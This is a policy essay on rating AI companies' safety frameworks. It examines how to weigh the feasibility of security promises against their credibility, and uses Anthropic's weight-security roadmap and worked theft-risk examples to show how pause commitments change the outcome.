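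The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embed could provide much stronger evidence, but how much they help outsiders judge whether a safeguard is feasible depends on what they see and what they know. Evaluators who attend planning meetings may notice that a safeguard is falling behind months before the company announces a delay. If they see only a model's test results, they can judge whether it has crossed a threshold, but not whether the security team will finish on time. METR, which is supplying Anthropic's evaluators, specializes in measuring what models can do, while judging whether a company can protect its model weights takes people who know about data centers, chips and espionage.

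### A promise assessed from public evidence

Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. This goal is a good test because it is the main dated target for security, the safeguard that outsiders find hardest to judge. The table applies the three feasibility indicators to the goal, using only public information.

| Indicator | Encouraging evidence | Discouraging evidence | Still unknown |
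|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Anthropic can meet the goal without finishing every item | Some protections against states depend on hardware that was not ready for production in 2024 | Which items it will leave out, and what RAND level the rest would achieve |
| Competence | It met its own ASL-3 standard, built isolated-network prototypes and fixed more than 18,000 security issues | Staff disagreed about which insiders ASL-3 covered, and misconfigured tests let models into three organizations | Whether it has fixed the causes of those failures |
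| Resources | It redirected about 150 product engineers to security, and delayed training partly to improve weight security | The engineers moved after embarrassing incidents and could move back | How many people and how much money the work needs, and how much of each it will have until July |

The evidence on resources is the most encouraging. Anthropic delayed a new model, which is expensive, so it probably didn't do this just to look serious. It also postponed its isolated-network prototype in May to start on these improvements sooner, which suggests that managers consider them a priority.

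Anthropic's competence is harder to assess. It finished four of its five earlier roadmap goals no more than a week late, but most of those were much smaller projects. The number of issues it fixed is impressive but hard to interpret, since an issue could be anything from an outdated password to a flaw that exposes the weights.

Outsiders mostly cannot see how difficult the goal is. If the list consists largely of controls that other companies already use, the goal is an ordinary, if large, engineering project. If the list relies on new hardware or intensive staff vetting, Anthropic could miss the date through no fault of its own. Requiring only a strong majority of the items protects the company against a few such failures, but also lets it postpone the hardest ones and still declare success.

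On this evidence, a rater could reasonably give the goal a B or a C for feasibility. Anthropic will probably report that it has met the goal, perhaps somewhat late. The public evidence doesn't support a confident prediction about which attackers its weights will then be safe from.

An auditor could quickly narrow the range from the full list, the status of each item and the people assigned to it. Anthropic could also publish how many items are on the list and how many it has finished, which would help outsiders without revealing any weakness. Suppose there were 100 items, a strong majority meant 80, and the company had finished 30 by the start of December. It would need to complete about seven a month to meet the deadline, and by March anyone could see whether it was keeping up.

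## How unreachable promises should count in a grade

A rater who gives a promise a B or a C for feasibility must still decide how much weight that grade should have relative to the others. In the 2024 rubric, credibility means how likely a framework would be to keep risks acceptable "if adhered to", so raters grade it on the assumption that the company will keep its word. A developer that replaces a modest safeguard with a much stronger one can therefore raise its credibility grade while lowering its feasibility grade. Its robustness grade may rise too, because Alaga and colleagues count measures stronger than necessary as a safety margin. The rubric doesn't weight the criteria, so a rater can't use it to tell whether the change improved the framework.

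Alaga and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They would not praise a framework that got an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else, which is one reason they advise against a single overall grade. But they expect readers to combine the grades anyway, probably with equal weights, and think someone may need to work out a better way to combine them.

### Four ways to combine two grades

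In this example, an A is worth five points, a B four, and so on down to zero for an F. The grades apply to three promises. The first, an unreachable promise, is for a safeguard that would work very well but that the developer can't build. The second, an empty promise, is easy for the developer to keep but protects nobody. The third is for a moderately effective safeguard that the developer can probably deliver.

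| Promise | Credibility | Feasibility | Average | Product (out of 25) | At least a C for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | No |
| Empty | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | No |
| Moderate | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 12 | Yes |

A rater who reports the two grades separately loses no information. A government deciding whether to rely on the developer can look at the F, and a researcher comparing ideas for safeguards can look at the A. The developer will presumably advertise the A. Because a whole framework gets one feasibility grade, the developer can also obscure a promise it can't keep by surrounding it with twenty that it can. To prevent this, a rater has to grade the most important promises individually, which takes longer.

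If a rater averages the grades for all seven criteria, credibility and feasibility each count for a seventh. A point of credibility then makes up for a lost point of feasibility, so a developer gets the same grade for promising the impossible as for promising nothing. Averaging can also introduce weights that nobody chose. If the rater first averages within the rubric's three categories, credibility counts for a sixth, because it is one of two effectiveness criteria, and feasibility counts for a ninth, because it is one of three adherence criteria. Promising the impossible then gets a higher grade than promising nothing.

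The weights that Stelling and colleagues chose and published show that an ambitious promise added very little to G42's overall grade, which averages many criteria. G42 got 90%, the best score, on one criterion for promising security that even state-sponsored attackers would be highly unlikely to defeat, but that criterion makes up less than 1% of the total. G42 got 10% on another criterion, which requires proof that a company's security measures are sufficient and counts for about twice as much.

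For the same reason, a pause commitment barely affects the overall score. The criterion for halting development when safeguards aren't ready is worth about 3% of the total. Anthropic's 2025 policy scored 50% on that criterion and 34% overall. If it had scored zero on the criterion and the same on everything else, its overall score would have been about 32%.

Multiplying the grades lowers the score of a framework that fails on either one. Alaga and colleagues suggest something like this in a footnote, where they multiply the grades for the three categories and attach a weight to each. As written, the weights would not affect the ranking, because every framework's score would be multiplied by the same numbers. A rater who wanted effectiveness to count for more could square it. Among the imaginary frameworks they use to illustrate the rubric, one gets a D for credibility and an F for feasibility,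 another gets the reverse, and a third gets an E for both. All three average one point, but only the third has a product above zero.

The unreachable promise scores zero partly because the scale happens to make an F worth zero points. If an F were worth one point and an A six, the unreachable promise would score 6 out of 36 and the moderate one 20. An F may also lower the score only a little if the rater averages the criteria within each category before multiplying. A developer with an F for feasibility and an A for both compliance and empowerment would still average 3.3 points for adherence.

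Multiplying the two grades gives a developer a reason to balance them. A developer with an A for credibility and an E for feasibility scores 5. If it weakens its promise until both grades are a C, it scores 9. The rater may have wanted this, but the developer could also have raised its score by getting better at the work, and editing a promise is much easier.

A rater can instead require a minimum grade on each criterion. Then a developer can't offset a low grade on one with a high grade on the other, but it gains nothing by exceeding the minimum unless the rater ranks the frameworks that pass. If the rater applies the minimum to the least feasible promise in a framework, the developer can turn a fail into a pass by deleting that promise, without changing how it protects its models.

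How to combine two scores depends on whether strength in one criterion can make up for weakness in the other. Stelling and colleagues sometimes take the higher score, for example when outside verification can stand in for a company's own evidence. Credibility and feasibility can't substitute for each other, because a safeguard has to both exist and work. This is a reason to multiply their scores or take the lower one rather than average them.

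### What happens when the developer falls short

None of these rules accounts for what a developer does when it can't deliver. Multiplying credibility by feasibility, which resembles multiplying a safeguard's benefit by the chance of getting it, treats all failures alike. But a developer that fails might either stop or train the model with poorly protected weights.

For example, suppose a developer is about to train a model that thieves want to steal. The chance of theft is 40% with no added safeguard, 30% with a moderate one and 5% with a very strong one. The developer has a 90% chance of delivering the moderate safeguard, so promising it gives a risk of 31% (90% of 30, plus 10% of 40). It has only a 5% chance of delivering the very strong one, so promising that gives a risk of about 38%. The moderate promise is better here, even though the safeguard is much weaker. The developer would need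 about a 26% chance of delivering the very strong safeguard for the two promises to give the same risk.

Now suppose the developer pauses half the time when it fails to deliver the strong safeguard, and that a pause removes the risk. The strong promise then gives a risk of about 19%. The strong and moderate promises would carry equal risk if the developer were instead about 19% likely to pause. (The two 19% figures match by coincidence.) If the developer were equally likely to pause after failing to deliver the moderate safeguard, the break-even point would rise only to about 21%, because that failure is rare.

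Almost all of the improvement comes from the pause. A developer that promised no safeguard, but held back half of its dangerous models before training them, would have a risk of 20%. So a rater who gave credit for the very strong safeguard would be rewarding the wrong part of the promise. In this example, the requirement is useful mainly because failing to meet it makes the developer stop.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much the moderate safeguard reduces the chance of theft. If it lowered the chance only to 35%, a 7% chance of pausing would be enough. If it lowered the chance to 20%, the chance of pausing would have to be about 43%. A pause may also remove only part of the risk, for example if it stops the release but not the training. If a pause removes half the risk, the original break-even point doubles to about 38%.

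No rater can estimate the chance of a long pause precisely, because developers have so far stopped work for weeks rather than years. But with the original numbers, a rater only needs to judge whether the chance that the developer will stop is above or below one-fifth.

### Partial progress and extra harm

So far, we have assumed that a failed attempt adds no protection. Real security work usually leaves some, such as better locks or fewer people with access to the weights. If every failed attempt at the very strong safeguard still produced the moderate one, the risk would be about 29% even without a pause, slightly lower than if the developer had promised the moderate safeguard directly. This advantage disappears if fewer than about three-quarters of failed attempts leave the moderate safeguard in place.

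Failure can also do harm if staff neglected routine security or outsiders dropped other plans in the meantime. Suppose this raises the chance of theft after a failure to 45%.

| Promise | What happens if the developer falls short | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | It can't fall short | 40% |
| Moderate | It continues with no added protection | 31% |
| Very strong | It continues with no added protection | About 38% |
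| Very strong | It continues, and the failed attempt has done extra harm | 43% |
| Very strong | It continues with the moderate safeguard | About 29% |
| Very strong | It pauses half the time and otherwise continues with no added protection | About 19% |
| Very strong | It pauses half the time and otherwise continues with the moderate safeguard | 14.5% |

The unreachable promise is slightly better than the empty one if failure does no extra harm, but worse if failure raises the chance of theft even from 40% to 42%. Oliver Habryka believes that people changed their strategies because of Anthropic's promise to resist state attackers. Anyone who agrees with him therefore has good reason to rate that promise below saying nothing, while someone who thinks hardly anyone relied on it does not.

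All these figures apply only if the developer builds a model that needs the safeguard. A company far behind the leaders may never build one, so it can make an ambitious promise with little risk of having to keep it. Stelling and colleagues found that, on 16 of their 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five they considered leaders. One explanation they offer is that such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. A rater should therefore consider how soon a company is likely to have to keep a promise, and give little credit for one it will probably never have to keep.

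### Where the fault lies

A developer can't tell from an F for feasibility what it should change. The fault may lie in the promise, its date, the developer, or the lack of a commitment to stop, depending on why the safeguard can't be delivered.

If a company promises to monitor everyone who uses a model whose weights anyone can download, the promise itself should get an F for feasibility. It also shouldn't raise the credibility grade, because the company has no way to keep it. The company should instead promise to withhold the weights of any model that needs monitoring.

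When a developer promises a safeguard that nobody can build yet, such as full protection of training against the most capable states, the fault is mostly in the promised date. The grade also depends on how the rater reads the commitment. Alaga and colleagues accept that the ideal framework might lean toward training no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. A rater could read this as a promise to produce the verification and give it an F, or as a promise not to train without it and give it an A, since not training is technically easy. The A is fair only if the developer says plainly that it will stop and can bear the consequences. The F is fair if the developer promises the verification by next year and says nothing about stopping.

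If nobody has solved a problem, failing to solve it is weak evidence about a developer's competence, but the developer is still responsible for having promised a date.

When other companies already have the safeguard, the problem is more likely to lie with the developer. A small company that promises misuse filters as good as Anthropic's by next month deserves a low grade, but the level of protection it promised may be right. Weakening that protection to get a better grade would make the public less safe, so the company should move the date or get help instead. A promise to hold the model back until the filters are ready is also fairly believable, since the company knows what it is waiting for and can see roughly how long others took.

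If a safeguard depends on governments or competitors, the company should promise only its own share and say what it will do if the others don't act. When a company blames others for a shortfall, a rater can ask whether it would still fall short if everyone else did their part. The rater can also ask whether the company could provide the safeguard alone by accepting slower progress. If it could, the company is at least partly unwilling, and blaming the shortfall entirely on feasibility would be too lenient.

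Even a promise that looks easy to keep needs a fallback. GovAI points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally under version 3.0. A rater could treat the fallback as a separate promise and ask whether it would keep the risk acceptable and whether the developer could carry it out.

### One framework, three grades

Suppose a developer already protects its weights against criminals. It promises to protect them against the most capable states by the time its models can automate AI research, which it expects in two years. It has no detailed plan for doing so and hasn't said it will stop if it fails.

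A rater who thinks unreachable promises do harm would give this framework a D or an F for feasibility and prefer a more modest promise the developer could keep. A rater who thinks the risk should determine the requirements would approve of the required level of security but fail the framework because the developer hasn't committed to stopping. A third, who wants to separate what safety requires from what the company will do, would ask the developer to move protection against states into its recommendations. That rater might then give the recommendations an A for credibility, and the remaining plan an A for feasibility and a D for credibility.

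Suppose the developer adds a commitment to pause and sets aside enough money to survive for two years without a new model. The rater who grades by the risk could pass the framework. The rater who wants two lists would put the pause in the company's own plan and grade it like any other promise. The rater who dislikes unreachable promises would probably be less impressed, because the prospect of stopping could still bias the developer's assessment of its models.

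The three raters disagree partly about facts that also come up in the theft example, such as the chance that the developer would pause, how much protection a failed attempt still provides, and how many people rely on the promise. Better evidence about these facts would bring the raters closer together.

How much an unreachable promise should lower a grade depends on what the grade is for. A government preparing for the theft of a dangerous model needs to predict what the developer will do, so it should care a lot about an F for feasibility. A regulator writing a safety standard needs to know what level of protection is enough, and may learn more from an ambitious framework that its developer can't follow yet. Alaga and colleagues want grading to serve both purposes, since they hope it will inform the public about companies' commitments and help regulators learn to judge frameworks. They also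 hope companies will compete for good grades. A rater who wants that has to consider how companies will react, because their quickest response to a low feasibility grade is to promise less.

In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says that the case for such policies always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which he now considers extremely unlikely. If that was their purpose, a requirement that no company could yet meet was still useful in 2023 as a draft for lawmakers. It became less useful as a law became less likely, even though the safeguard was no harder to build than before. A rater would have had reason to lower the grade if they valued the policy as a model for regulation, but not if they wanted a forecast.

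### Whether competitors excuse a shortfall

In the theft example, Anthropic's argument that stopping alone might not make the world safer concerns how much risk a pause removes. If a competitor trained an equally dangerous model with no added protection whenever the developer paused, the pause would remove none of the risk to the world, and the very strong promise would be no better than carrying on. If a competitor did this after more than about 81% of pauses, even a developer that was certain to pause would remove less risk than the moderate promise.

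Competitors' conduct strongly affects what a pause would achieve, but it doesn't make this developer's own weights any harder to steal. A rater can grade how well the framework limits the risk from the developer's own models, and separately discuss whether continuing rather than pausing was a reasonable choice. A careless competitor could make continuing more defensible without improving the grade.

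Raters who adjust the grade itself could help lower standards across the industry. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure their risk relative to one another, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for the rest. They report that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, unlike the previous version, lets the company justify a release partly by how little risk it adds compared with competitors. If raters accepted this reasoning, every company could keep its grade while protection got worse. Stelling and colleagues also relay the opposite concern from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

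A developer that will act only if its competitors do can say so. In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka argues that if Anthropic's commitments had always depended on other companies making similar ones, Anthropic could have written that into the policy. The policy did have an escape clause, but GovAI notes that it was in a footnote. A rater should lower the transparency grade for a condition that readers can easily miss, and estimate how likely the condition is to hold. If competitors have a 10% chance of adopting a safeguard, a promise to match them has at most a 10% chance of producing it.

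An openly conditional promise may be honest and easy to keep. A rater who wants a forecast can give it good grades for feasibility and transparency but a poor one for credibility. A rater who bases requirements on the risk would still fail the framework if the developer plans to go ahead when its competitors don't act, because its weights would be just as easy to steal.
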